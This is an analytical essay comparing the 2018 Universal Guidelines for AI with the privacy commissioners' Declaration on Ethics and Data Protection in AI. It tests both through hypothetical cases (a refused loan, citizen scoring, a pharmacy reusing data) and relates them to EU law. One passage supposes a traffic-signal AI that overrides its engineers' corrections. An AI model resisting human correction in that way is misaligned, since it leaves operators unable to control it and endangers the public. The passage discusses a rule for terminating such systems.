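# The Universal Guidelines for AI and the Privacy Commissioners' 2018 Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in AI

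## How two statements on AI came out of one conference

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence and the Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence are two short lists of principles for developing and using AI. Both bear the date 23 October 2018 and the place name Brussels, where the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) was meeting that week. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, released the Guidelines, which have twelve principles. The privacy commissioners adopted only the Declaration, which has six.

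A privacy commissioner heads a data protection authority, a public body that supervises how companies and government offices use personal data. The European Commission, in *What are Data Protection Authorities (DPAs) and how do I contact them?*, describes these authorities as independent bodies that can investigate, order corrections, give expert advice and handle complaints. For example, someone who believes that a bank has misused her records can complain to the authority, which can investigate and order the bank to change what it does. France has the CNIL, the United Kingdom has the Information Commissioner's Office, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU's own institutions.

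The authorities have met every year since their first conference in Bonn in 1979, according to the page *Global Privacy Assembly* by the BfDI, the German authority. The conference took the name Global Privacy Assembly in 2019. By September 2025 it had more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy organisation, set up The Public Voice in 1996 to promote public participation in decisions about the future of the internet (Think Digital Partners, 2018). By 2018 the coalition had been holding events for campaigners and regulators for years. There was also a precedent for paired texts in 2009, when the commissioners issued a Madrid Resolution on privacy and The Public Voice issued a Madrid Declaration.

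The Declaration came from the authorities' private meeting at the Brussels conference, and the Guidelines came from a side event. The authorities met at the Palais d'Egmont on 22 and 23 October. The conference then moved to the European Parliament on 24 and 25 October for a public session with more than 1,000 people, where Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was among the speakers. Outside organisations ran about forty side events around these meetings, according to the 2018 annual report of the EDPS, which hosted the conference with the Bulgarian authority.

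### The Guidelines

The Guidelines list no author, but EPIC and its president, Marc Rotenberg, were clearly central to the work. Before the release, the Michael Dukakis Institute, a US organisation on whose AI standards committee Rotenberg sat, ran a notice titled *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) that credited him with publishing the text. Homo Digitalis (2018), a Greek group that signed the Guidelines, also attributed them to EPIC. *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023), a later page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington organisation, credits computer scientists, human rights experts, campaigners and scientific societies. These accounts are compatible if EPIC drafted the text and the others commented and signed.

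The Public Voice's draft *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is dated 9 October and has an email address for comments and a blank space for signatories. It already contains twelve principles under nearly the same headings as the final version, so the changes in the two weeks before the launch were to wording and scope rather than structure.

Some edits made The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) less demanding than the draft. The final text omits a requirement that decisions be replicable and a ban on using data beyond the original purpose of collection. It also changes a duty to avoid "bias" to a duty to avoid "unfair bias". The draft would have forbidden national governments to keep any score on their citizens or residents. Read literally, that would have included a tax office's fraud rating. The final text bans only a "general-purpose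 score".

Other edits added duties. Institutions must now evaluate an AI system before they deploy it, whereas the draft only made them responsible for its decisions. They must put safety controls in place as well as assess the risks to public safety. The opening paragraphs now place primary responsibility on those who fund AI systems, as well as those who develop and deploy them. Neither version gives reasons for its wording, so it is impossible to tell which changes responded to comments and which the drafters made on their own.

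The coalition was more open about where its ideas came from. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) lists twenty sources. They include data protection laws (the US Privacy Act of 1974, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR); statements by two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery and the engineers' association IEEE; the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017; and four books, from Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Three of the four books' writers, O'Neil, Frank Pasquale and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, also signed the Guidelines; Weizenbaum had died in 2008. The Guidelines also take vocabulary from data protection. They refer to the obligations of "institutions"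 and the rights of "individuals" because older codes of fair information practice make the same division.

The Universal Guidelines were launched on the afternoon of 23 October at a three-hour symposium in the Palais d'Egmont. Only people registered for the commissioners' conference could attend, according to the programme, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018). EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reports that more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries had endorsed the text by then. The organisations included the American Association for the Advancement of Science and BEUC, the European consumer organisation.

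Signing stayed open after the launch. Two days later EPIC (2018) counted over 200 individuals and 50 organisations, and in April 2019 EPIC (2019) reported more than 260 experts and 60 organisations in 40 countries. These totals are best treated as approximate. Anyone could fill in the form, and the list that the Center for AI and Digital Policy republished has 76 organisations under the year 2018, including a string of random characters with an address in Fiji. A few individuals appear twice. The Center reopened the list in 2023, for the fifth anniversary, and collected well over a hundred more names.

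### Was it the first human rights framework for AI?

EPIC announced the Guidelines as "the first human rights framework for AI", both on the day of their release and in an advance notice, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels*. But five months earlier, on 16 May 2018, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now had launched the Toronto Declaration, which Access Now (2018) presented as "a declaration on human rights and artificial intelligence". EPIC and its partners knew of the Toronto Declaration, since the memorandum lists it as a source and Estelle Massé of Access Now, who had spoken for it at its launch, helped organise the Brussels symposium.

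EPIC could reply that the earlier document is narrower, which is partly right but not enough to support the claim as EPIC worded it. The Toronto Declaration, whose full title is *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, does concentrate on that one right and that one family of techniques, while the Guidelines cover transparency, safety, cybersecurity, profiling and the shutting down of systems. But the Toronto Declaration also describes many of its norms as "equally applicable" to AI in general, and it names privacy, free expression and access to remedies among the other rights at risk.

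The Toronto Declaration also has a firmer basis in human rights than the Guidelines. It works from international human rights law and sets out the duties of states, the duties of companies and the remedies victims should have. According to the memorandum, the Guidelines combine human rights doctrine with data protection law and professional ethics. Their 2018 source list does not include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though the copy put online for the anniversary does. A more modest claim, that the Guidelines were an early attempt to cover AI as a whole in terms of rights and duties, would be easy to accept. The memorandum is more careful than the press notices. In it, the coalition described some principles as new and "not previously found in similar policy frameworks", but did not call the Guidelines as a whole a first.

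### The Declaration

The commissioners' declaration had a longer history than the Universal Guidelines and fewer authors. According to the EDPS, it continued a discussion of AI, based on an EDPS paper, that the authorities had begun at their 2016 conference in Marrakesh. The EDPS had also been running a digital ethics programme since 2015, which included an advisory group of six experts and a public consultation in summer 2018 that drew 76 responses. As host of the 2018 conference, it chose ethics as the theme of the public session, and for the first time the private session covered a related subject, ethics and AI.

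The CNIL, the EDPS and the Italian Garante wrote the ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its title page lists fourteen other authorities as co-sponsors: those of Argentina, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Hong Kong, Hungary, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, Poland, Québec, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All three authors and eight of the fourteen co-sponsors were European.

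Only accredited members and observers could enter the session that adopted the Declaration. The conference programme (ICDPPC, 2018) set aside part of Monday afternoon for AI and scheduled the votes for Tuesday, before the side events. If the day ran to plan, the commissioners voted before the Guidelines were launched. According to the ICDPPC's press release, 236 delegates from 76 countries were in the room, though the EDPS's annual report gives 206. Under the conference's rules, members seek consensus first and otherwise decide by a majority of votes cast. Each country has one vote, so Canada and Québec, both co-sponsors, shared one vote.

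The official summary of decisions from the ICDPPC (2018) lists the Declaration as "adopted", to be followed by a permanent working group and a public consultation. The commissioners thus asked for comments after settling their text, unlike The Public Voice, which had asked for comments on a draft before settling its own. The Guidelines are not in the summary or among the six texts that the conference posted on its page *Closed Session*, where the Declaration appears with resolutions on e-learning platforms, consumer protection and the conference's own affairs.

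Later descriptions have blurred this. The Center for AI and Digital Policy writes that the Guidelines "were released at the Global Privacy Assembly Conference", in the European Parliament. They were actually released at a side event to the conference, in another building, and without a vote by the commissioners.

Neither document is binding. The Public Voice, a coalition of campaigners, cannot make law, so it asked others to take the Guidelines into "national law and international agreements". The commissioners do hold legal powers, but each holds them only under the law of their own country. Together they form a body without legal status, as the Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) confirm. Under the same rules, a declaration is a source of "enduring guidance" or a contribution to public debate. Members are only "encouraged" to report what they have done about one, in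 an article that the Brussels session added. A company that ignored the Declaration would face no penalty unless its conduct also broke a data protection statute, in which case the authority would act under the statute.

### The links between them

The Declaration and the Guidelines do not mention each other. The Guidelines' memorandum does not mention the Declaration either, though it names the commissioners' conference as the place of the announcement. That week EPIC reported the commissioners' vote on AI in a separate notice, *Buttarelli Opens Commissioners Conference* (2018), in a sentence that also covered e-learning, and did not connect the vote to its own project. The Council of Europe's *Annual global conference of data protection authorities* (2018) mentioned the Declaration and the symposium separately.

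Little follows from the missing citations. The Public Voice could hardly cite a text that the commissioners had yet to adopt, and a draft of the Guidelines was available to the commissioners for only two weeks. People on one side may still have read the other's work, but any case for influence has to rest on other evidence.

Giovanni Buttarelli was the European Data Protection Supervisor, so his office hosted the conference and was one of three that wrote the Declaration. He endorsed the Guidelines at the symposium on 23 October, as EPIC announced the same day, and the list of signatories includes his name and title. It is less clear how far this committed his office. The conference's page on side events (ICDPPC, 2018) has a notice that the EDPS "does not in any way endorse" the events or the content of their discussions, and the paragraph on the symposium in the EDPS's annual report does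 not mention the Guidelines. Most likely, Buttarelli gave his personal support, with the weight that his position lent it, and the institution took no decision. Speaking at the closing session at the end of the week, Rotenberg thanked Buttarelli and the commissioners for supporting The Public Voice, according to EPIC's *ICDPPC 2018 Conference Highlights* (2018).

The symposium's programme listed five other commissioners as speakers. Elizabeth Denham of the United Kingdom and Helen Dixon of Ireland were on a panel that Rotenberg moderated, and Eduardo Bertoni of Argentina was on the other panel. All three led authorities that had co-sponsored the Declaration, and EPIC's later report confirms that they took part. The closed session had just elected Denham to chair the conference's executive committee. Her predecessor, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, was also on the programme. She was president of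 the CNIL, another of the three authorities that wrote the Declaration. The fifth commissioner was Andrea Jelinek, head of the Austrian authority.

*The Public Voice* (2018), a participant's report from the Michael Dukakis Institute, goes further and says the panellists "officially" published the Guidelines. That overstates what the regulators did, since none of the five is among the individual signatories of 2018. Apart from Buttarelli, the only signatory listed under an authority behind the Declaration is Andrzej Kaczmarek of UODO, the Polish co-sponsor.

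## A refused loan: what both texts offer the individual

A woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software estimates how likely she is to repay and, because the estimate is below the bank's threshold, sends her a refusal within seconds. No employee has looked at the application. The estimate is low partly because her file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with a similar name.

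This hypothetical case involves the first seven principles of The Public Voice's Guidelines. Each has at least a partial counterpart in the lettered clauses of the ICDPPC's Declaration.

| Guidelines | Wording | Declaration | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | "right to know the basis of an AI decision" | 3, 5a | transparency "should be improved"; access to data "where applicable" |
| 2. Human determination | "right to a final determination made by a person" | 5c | right not to be subject to a solely automated decision "where applicable", otherwise a right to challenge it |
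| 3. Identification | responsible institution "must be made known to the public" | 2a, in part | "promoting accountability" to individuals and others |
| 4. Fairness | institutions "must ensure" that systems do not reflect unfair bias | 6 | unlawful bias "should be reduced and mitigated" |
| 5. Assessment and accountability | deployment "only after an adequate evaluation" | 2a, 4b | "assessing and documenting the expected impacts" |
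| 6. Accuracy, reliability and validity | institutions "must ensure" all three in decisions | 6c | "reasonable steps" towards accurate data |
| 7. Data quality | institutions "must establish data provenance" | 6c | "reasonable steps", with no mention of provenance |

In the Guidelines, individuals "have the right" and institutions "must", so it is usually clear who owes what to whom. The Declaration states most of its principles without naming anyone who has to act. Clause 3, for example, says that transparency "should be improved", and the first method it lists is investing in research on explainable AI. A bank could fund that research at a university and claim to follow clause 3 without telling the refused applicant anything.

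The contrast has exceptions. Guideline 5 uses "should" where the guidelines around it use "must", and the Declaration introduces its principles with a sentence saying that all AI systems "shall fully respect human rights". Neither text binds the bank, so the wording matters mostly to people who want to build on it. A legislator could copy Guideline 4 into a statute almost unchanged, but before using clause 6 would have to decide who must do what and how much reduction is enough.

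### The reasons for the refusal

Under Guideline 1 the applicant may learn "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". If the bank complied, she would find out that the debt had counted against her and could reply that it was not hers. In the explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice put the main emphasis on decisions that, like this one, go against the person. The coalition conceded that she might be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but held that an explanation must still be possible. That seems to rule out a model so opaque that the bank's own staff could not work out why it had refused her.

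The Declaration offers her less specific information, but earlier, when she applies. Under clause 3d, people should always receive appropriate information when they deal directly with an AI system or provide personal data for one to process. The bank's website should therefore tell her that software will handle her application. Clause 3e adds information on the system's "purpose and effects", but neither clause entitles her to the reasons for her refusal.

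Clause 5a helps a little, because it covers the right of access to personal data "where applicable". In a country with such a right, she could ask for her file and discover the debt. She still would not know whether the bank had refused her because of the debt or would have refused her anyway because of her income.

### A decision by a person

On a plain reading of Guideline 2 of the Universal Guidelines, the loan applicant can insist that a bank employee decide. The guideline has no exceptions. It applies in every country, to a phone contract as well as a mortgage, regardless of the decision's effect on the person.

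The memorandum makes this less absolute. In it, The Public Voice accepted that in many instances it would not be "possible or practical" to put a human decision before an automated one, and gave the example of a self-driving car, where no one could approve each use of the brakes. In such cases the principle instead requires a person to assess the outcome when the system fails.

The concession seems not to cover an ordinary loan. Bank employees decided on loans long before software did, and an applicant can wait a day for an answer, while a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian has to act immediately. But the memorandum gives no test of what is practical, and a lender that handles thousands of tiny credit requests an hour would surely claim the exception. The word "fails" is also a problem, because a refusal based on someone else's debt looks to the bank like any other refusal. Somebody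 has to notice the failure before a person can assess it, and the applicant is the most likely to do so, provided that she has already had an explanation.

Clause 5c of the Declaration is narrower, covering only decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and significantly affect the person. A refused loan would normally meet both conditions. The right also applies only "where applicable", a phrase the Declaration does not define. It probably means "where the law grants such a right", since clause 5a uses the same phrase to qualify rights of access and erasure that exist in some countries and not in others. Where the right does not apply, the individual should be able to challenge the decision.

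Neither text specifies how much work the human must do. If an employee simply clicked "confirm" on every refusal, the decisions would no longer be solely automated, at least on paper, and this would arguably satisfy Guideline 2 as well. The commissioners returned to this problem in a 2025 resolution on human oversight.

### The refusal under EU law

If the bank is in Germany, the applicant can rely on Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Clause 5c closely follows the wording of this article, which gives people the right not to have software alone make decisions about them that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

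The right has three exceptions. A bank may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So even in the EU, an applicant may receive an automated refusal and have to ask for human intervention afterwards. Clause 5c similarly provides a right to challenge the decision when the right to avoid it does not apply. Guideline 2 goes further than both because it always entitles the applicant to a final decision made by a person.

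The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The facts of the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, resemble those of the invented loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

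OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse on 18 October 2018, five days before the two Brussels texts came out. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could already count as a decision.

The CJEU held that the score itself could count as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not owe OQ an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

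The judges described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which people do not have to invoke. The applicant's bank therefore needs to meet one of the exceptions before it runs the system, even if nobody objects. The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. That depended on whether German law validly authorised it, a question the judges left to the court in Wiesbaden.

A later case concerned the explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low. Yet the information the agency later gave her showed her credit standing as very good. She had already won a final ruling that the agency owed her more information, but the authority responsible for enforcing it refused her request.

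The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the GDPR's rules on access give people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet that standard. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant, the useful explanation would be that the bank would have lent her the money if the debt had not been in her file. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

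This is a better test than the one in Guideline 1, which a bank could literally meet by disclosing its "factors", "logic" and "techniques" in a form that helped nobody. The CJEU started from the explanation's purpose, which is to let the person contest the decision.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Under the proposal, a bank could have relied on the contract exception even if an employee could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

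The change then seems to have lost support among the member states. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to be gone from the first compromise text in the Council, where the national governments negotiate. The governments agreed their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes several amendments to the GDPR in that position but mentions none to Article 22. The European Parliament had yet to settle its own position, and negotiations with the Council could not start until it did. The applicant therefore still had the rights in the original Article 22.

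### The refusal without such a law

If the bank is in a country with no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, the applicant still has a right under clause 5c of the Declaration to challenge the refusal. The clause does not specify who should hear the challenge or whether it has to be a person, so a bank could run her application through the same software again and count that as the review.

The Declaration also does not entitle her to the reasons for the refusal, so she might have to argue her case without knowing them. This is a serious defect because, as the CJEU explained in the Austrian case, people who cannot understand what led to a decision cannot make full use of a right to contest it. The Declaration relies on national law for the stronger right and for access to her file, so it offers her the least protection where national law is weak.

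Under Guideline 2, she should get a human decision in this country too. But no statute backs the guideline, so she could not enforce it in court, and even a sympathetic regulator would have no power to act on it. Its practical use is as a demand to the legislature, as the coalition intended. Clause 5c would be easier for a government to accept but would give the applicant less.

### Who answers for the refusal

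The applicant knows the name of the bank, but the score may come from a credit agency and the software from a third company, and they may never have heard of either. Guideline 3 requires that the public know which institution is responsible for an AI system. The Public Voice justified this in the memorandum on the grounds that the system typically holds a great deal of information about the individual, while the individual may not even know who operates it.

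The principle refers to "the institution responsible" in the singular, which is awkward when several are involved. OQ faced this problem when SCHUFA said its customers were responsible. Guideline 5 makes institutions responsible for an AI system's decisions, and the preamble spreads that responsibility across funders, developers and deployers. A court could apply this, but it might well find three institutions responsible rather than one.

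The Declaration has no duty of identification. Clause 3d would let the applicant know that she was dealing with an AI system, but not whose it was. Clause 2a promotes accountability "to individuals, supervisory authorities and other third parties as appropriate" through audits, monitoring and impact assessments, and clause 2b calls for joint responsibility along the whole chain of those involved. Joint responsibility suits modern lending better than holding a single institution responsible, but it is of little use to the applicant if she cannot find out who belongs to the chain.

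### Bias, prior assessment and wrong data

Suppose the software also marks down applicants from her postcode, where many residents belong to an ethnic minority. Under Guideline 4, the bank must ensure that the system does not reflect "unfair bias" or make impermissible discriminatory decisions. Clause 6 of the Declaration says that "unlawful" bias should be "reduced and mitigated".

Clause 6 of the Declaration addresses "unlawful" bias, so it may not cover the use of postcodes in a country whose law does not restrict it. Germany does restrict it. The statute at issue in the SCHUFA case bars scores based exclusively on address data. Guideline 4 uses "unfair", which can extend beyond the law, but someone then has to decide what it means, and the memorandum concedes that there is "no simple answer". The coalition started from the premise that all automated systems make decisions that reflect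 bias. If so, no bank can remove bias completely, and what Guideline 4 requires depends on how "unfair" is defined. The commissioners' target is lower and more realistic, though they also included a general fairness principle and a call, in clause 1b, to consider the effects on groups.

The two texts are closer on assessment, and the Declaration is in some ways more thorough. Under Guideline 5, the bank should evaluate the system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it. Under clause 4b, assessment starts at the beginning of the project, continues through the system's life and must be documented. Those documents could help a data protection authority investigating the applicant's complaint, because they would show whether the bank had ever considered mistaken identity. But the Declaration attaches no consequence to the findings, so a bank could follow clause 4b, document the danger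 of mixing up customers and still launch the system. In the memorandum, by contrast, The Public Voice described the assessment as a way to determine whether a system should exist, and wrote that a project with substantial risks "should not move forward".

Guideline 6 of the Universal Guidelines requires the bank to ensure that its decisions are accurate, reliable and valid. Guideline 7 also requires data provenance, a record of where the data came from, which the bank could use to trace the debt entry to the original creditor and see that it concerned another person. The Declaration's clause 6c requires only "reasonable steps" to keep the data accurate, up to date and as complete as possible. If the bank had bought the data from a reputable agency and made routine checks, it could plausibly have met clause 6c and still refused the woman a loan over someone else's debt, which would have breached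 Guideline 6.

Clause 6c is also oddly placed under the principle on bias and discrimination. A mix-up between two similar names might have nothing to do with any group, though bad data can produce discrimination. Neither text expressly gives the applicant a right to have the entry corrected. The Guidelines make accuracy the institution's duty, and clause 5a mentions erasure but not correction. But the GDPR includes a right to rectification, so in Germany she could have the debt removed from her record whatever happened to the loan.

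### How a study of 84 documents placed the two texts

Three researchers at ETH Zurich read both texts soon after they appeared. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. The researchers found the documents through link collections, Google searches and the documents' own references, and kept adding more until 23 April 2019. One researcher then tagged the relevant text with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these under eleven broader principles.

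Transparency was the most common principle, in 73 of the 84 documents, but the researchers found that the documents meant different things by it. Although a simple count would record "transparency" for both Brussels texts, the researchers' passage on where transparency applies cites the Guidelines (reference 40) under automated decisions and the Declaration (reference 28) under interaction between humans and AI. This matches the loan case, in which Guideline 1 entitles the applicant to know the basis of the refusal and clause 3d calls for her to be told beforehand that she is dealing with a machine.

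Jobin and colleagues cite both texts on preventing, monitoring or mitigating unwanted bias. Of the two, they cite only the Declaration on the possibility of appealing or challenging decisions, and only the Guidelines on disclosing who is responsible for AI.

The citations in the running text do not show the full coding, though, so a missing citation proves little. For example, the researchers do not cite the Guidelines when discussing malicious hacking, even though one of the Guidelines' twelve principles requires institutions to secure AI systems against cybersecurity threats.

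## Citizen scores, loss of control and reused data: what only one text covers

Both texts contain some form of the principles that applied to the refused loan, but they differ more in other cases. The Guidelines explicitly prohibit a government from scoring its whole population and an operator from keeping an uncontrollable system running. The Declaration is stricter about a firm training software on old customer records.

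### A score for every resident

Suppose a national ministry uses software to give every resident a score from 0 to 1,000, based on tax records, traffic fines, school reports and unpaid bills. Other offices use the score as they like. The housing office puts people with low scores at the back of the queue, and the border police search them more often.

Guideline 11 of the Universal Guidelines forbids this. It bans establishing or maintaining a "general-purpose score", so the ministry would be in breach even if every entry were correct, the formula were public and no office had yet used the number. The ban covers only national governments, so, read literally, it would not stop a city from scoring its residents.

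The Public Voice compared such scores in the memorandum to universal identifiers, such as a single number that links someone's tax, health and police files. Data protection law disfavours these identifiers and sometimes prohibits them, because they make it easy to profile a person across areas of life. The coalition considered a universal score even worse, because it also carries "a predetermined outcome across multiple domains of human activity". In the example, a resident's traffic fines would affect her place in the housing queue before any housing official looked at her needs.

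The coalition also saw some risk of universal scores in the private sector, but did not ban them there. It argued that competition and regulation could conceivably restrain a company, while nothing could counterbalance a government's score. This argument is weak. Competition between credit agencies does little for the people they score, because the agencies' customers are the lenders. Courts and elections can also restrain a government, at least in a democracy. A better reason to single out governments is that residents cannot choose to stop dealing with them.

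Many readers probably thought of China. In the foreword to the first country index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which Rotenberg now leads, former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis linked the Guidelines to a Chinese system that scores each person on "allegiance to the government" (CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020)). Neither the Guidelines nor the memorandum mentions China. In practice, China's social credit system has consisted of blacklists and local schemes, with no single national score for everyone, so much of it might fall outside Guideline 11.

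The ICDPPC's Declaration has no such ban. Clause 1c recognises "the need for delineation and boundaries on certain uses", but the Declaration does not name those uses. The ministry would have more trouble with clause 1a, which rules out using data in ways incompatible with the original purpose of collection. Schools write reports to help educate children, and searching those reports at the border years later seems hard to reconcile with that purpose. A critic could therefore use the Declaration to oppose the reuse of data in the score, though not the score itself. If the government collected new data for scoring, this argument might fail.

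Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has since banned some social scoring. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and was among the Act's first measures, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists among the major policy news of that year. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ministry's system would very likely fall under the ban, since traffic fines have nothing to do with housing.

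The Act goes further than Guideline 11 because it binds companies and city councils as well as national governments. A letting platform could break it by turning tenants away because of unrelated behaviour on social media. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only public authorities. By widening it, the legislators rejected the distinction that the coalition had defended.

The Act is narrower in another respect, because it prohibits scoring on account of the treatment that follows, whereas Guideline 11 prohibits the score itself. A ministry that could show every use of its score was relevant and proportionate would have a defence under the Act but not under the guideline. The overlap between the two bans does not show that the EU took the idea from the Guidelines.

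### A system that no one can control

Suppose a company runs an AI system that sets a city's traffic signals. After an update, the system starts overriding the engineers' corrections. They can still cut its power, but they can no longer change its timings.

Under Guideline 12, the company must terminate the system if human control is "no longer possible". The memorandum calls this the "ultimate statement of accountability". Its brief justification is that systems must remain within human control, so one that does not should be terminated.

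The guideline does not specify who decides that control has been lost. The company has a financial reason to wait, and the city may not find out until there has been an accident. The guideline also gives no test for loss of control. If the system overrode one correction in a hundred, or accepted every correction and reversed it an hour later, the engineers could disagree about whether that counted.

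If "control" includes the ability to switch the system off, an institution that has lost control cannot comply with the guideline. It makes more sense to read the guideline as applying when people can no longer correct the system but can still stop it. On that reading, the company needs a reliable off switch from the start. Guideline 8 supports this for traffic signals, since it requires institutions to put safety controls on AI systems that direct physical devices. The Guidelines do not expressly require institutions to build in a way of stopping purely digital systems, such as trading software.

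Termination can also be dangerous. If the signals went dark at rush hour, people might die. Guideline 12 has no exception for such cases and does not require a fallback, though a sensible operator would prepare one.

The Declaration treats control mainly as a matter of information. Clause 3e calls for adequate information on an AI system's purpose and effects, partly "to enable overall human control". The company could satisfy this clause by publishing accurate reports that its signals were not responding to the engineers, and still leave the signals on. Clause 2a includes continuous monitoring and a periodic review of oversight mechanisms, which could help the company notice the problem early, but the commissioners named no consequence for a system that fails the review.

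In 2025, seven years after the Brussels conference, CAIDP was still asking governments to adopt a termination obligation. Its policy recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) include human oversight throughout an AI system's life, "including a Termination Obligation". *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) lists the same obligation among the organisation's aims for that year.

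### Data collected for something else

An online pharmacy has kept ten years of messages in which customers asked about their orders and, often, their illnesses. It now uses the messages to train a general-purpose chatbot, which it plans to sell to insurers.

The pharmacy would be subject to clause 1a of the Declaration, whose rule on incompatible purposes is known as purpose limitation. The rule allows some reuse. The pharmacy could probably use the messages to train its own staff to answer similar questions, since customers might reasonably expect that. They would hardly expect a description of their symptoms to go into a product for insurers. The clause's reference to "reasonable expectations" gives the pharmacy's critics a fairly good argument, although the commissioners did not explain how to judge compatibility in a difficult case.

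Clause 1a also applies the idea to AI systems themselves, whose use should remain consistent with their original purposes. The usual rule concerns only data. If the pharmacy had built software to spot dangerous combinations of medicines and later used it to set customers' prices, the new use would conflict with the clause even if the pharmacy had collected no new data.

Under clause 4a, the pharmacy should also protect privacy when it plans the processing and when it carries it out, for example by removing names before training starts. Clause 5a includes the rights to object to processing and to have data erased, "where applicable". A customer who learned of the plan in time could object. Erasure is harder after training, because deleting her messages from the archive does not remove what the chatbot has learned from them. The Declaration does not address this problem. The commissioners took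 up training data again in a 2025 resolution.

The Guidelines would not stop the pharmacy from training its chatbot on customers' messages. Guideline 7 would require it to use good, relevant data and record their provenance, but the pharmacy could record that the messages came from its customers and still train on them. Guideline 1 covers only an AI decision "that concerns" the person, and a customer whose messages went into the chatbot may never be the subject of one.

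The coalition may have dropped the draft's rule on reusing data because it thought privacy law already covered this. The memorandum assumes that AI involves "some degree of automated decision-making", and the Guidelines concentrate on those decisions and the people they affect. They offer much less to people who only supply the data.

### Safety, secrecy and society

The Guidelines also include duties on public safety and cybersecurity that the Declaration lacks. Guideline 8, on public safety, is limited to physical devices, but Guideline 9, on cybersecurity, is not. The coalition explained in the memorandum that hostile actors may target even a well-designed system, so developers and operators have to take attacks into account. The commissioners noted concerns about "malicious use" in their preamble but did not include a principle addressing them. The privacy measures in clause 4a would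 probably include keeping hackers away from personal data, but they would not obviously cover an attack that made a delivery robot drive into a crowd without exposing anyone's records.

Guideline 10 prohibits secret profiling systems. According to the memorandum, this ban follows from the identification duty in Guideline 3. The ban has no exception for police or intelligence services, so many governments would find it hard to accept.

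It is unclear how secret a profiling system must be for Guideline 10 to prohibit it. CAIDP's 2020 index describes a British tool for sorting visa applications that turned out to be opaque and to discriminate against certain nationalities. After a legal challenge, the government promised to redesign the process. A narrow reading of Guideline 10 would allow a tool that applicants know exists, even if they don't know how it ranks them, though other guidelines on transparency and fairness would still apply. The Declaration could help a person who had supplied the data herself, since clause 3d requires that she be informed, but it has no general ban on profiles that others compile without her knowledge.

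The commissioners paid more attention to harm that no single person can easily see. Clause 1b calls for considering the effects of AI on groups and "on society at large" as well as on the individual. British exam results in 2020 show why this matters. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm estimated grades partly from each school's past results. Nearly 40 per cent of students had their grades reduced, according to the same index, and the calculations favoured elites. A talented student at a low-achieving school could have used Guideline 1 to find out why her grade had fallen, but one explanation would not have revealed the pattern across the country.

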